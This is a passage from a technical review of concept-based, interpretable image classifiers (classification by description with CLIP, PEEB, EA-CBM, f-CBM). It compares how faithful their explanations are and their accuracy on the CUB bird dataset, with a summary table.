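The meaning claim still needs testing. A generative model that recognises a refinery may answer yes when asked about a flare stack because refineries usually have them. Testing the model on the photograph pairs that exposed the problem in CLIP, one with the part and one without, would show how often this happens. The method can also be slow. GPT-3's lists for ImageNet contain about 5,800 descriptors in total, and checking them all would take a separate question for each descriptor on every image, while CLIP needs only one pass through its image encoder per image.

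Asking for the label and the explanation together takes less computation, but it no longer supports the claim that the decision is a sum of the described features' contributions. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) evaluates multimodal models that do this in five formats of increasing formal complexity. The prompt includes an instruction to use only visible evidence and no outside knowledge, but nothing in the procedure forces the label to follow from the concepts the model writes down.

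In a similar test, Pham and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an earlier multimodal model, the phrases for all 200 bird species and asked it to name the bird. It was right 69.40% of the time, more often than PEEB. The prompt also listed the species names, so the result doesn't show how much the phrases contributed.

### The designs compared

Four of the designs have results on CUB, although the conditions differ too much for a ranking by accuracy.

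| Design | Sum claim | Meaning claim | Dependence claim | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by description | Holds | CLIP's scores barely detect whether a part is in view | Labels depend mostly on the class name | 53.78%, no training on birds |
| PEEB | Holds, with one term per part | Partial, since some phrases transfer to new species and others have changed meaning | Labels depend on the phrases, with no test that edits the parts in photographs | 64.33%, or 88.80% after further training on CUB |
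| EA-CBM | Holds, by concept and by position | Good for the region, weak for the property on birds | Concept scores depend on the region, effect on labels not measured | 86.0% |
| f-CBM | Holds, with a curve for each concept | Limited by the similarity scores used as labels | Corrected scores improve the labels, with no test that edits images | 85.3%, 15 species, with added text |

These designs need not lose much accuracy if there is enough training data. PEEB's best result on CUB is within two points of a strong conventional network (90.10%), and EA-CBM is slightly more accurate than a linear classifier on the same CLIP model's features (84.4%). But EA-CBM also retrains the last block of the image encoder, and its accuracy on CUB dropped to 75.5% when that block was frozen.

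These designs are less flexible than Menon and Vondrick's classifier, which accepts any phrase for any class without training. PEEB accepts new phrases only for a fixed set of parts, so it suits birds or dogs but not the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which have no common set of parts. Adding a concept to EA-CBM requires labeling images, marking regions and retraining the model.
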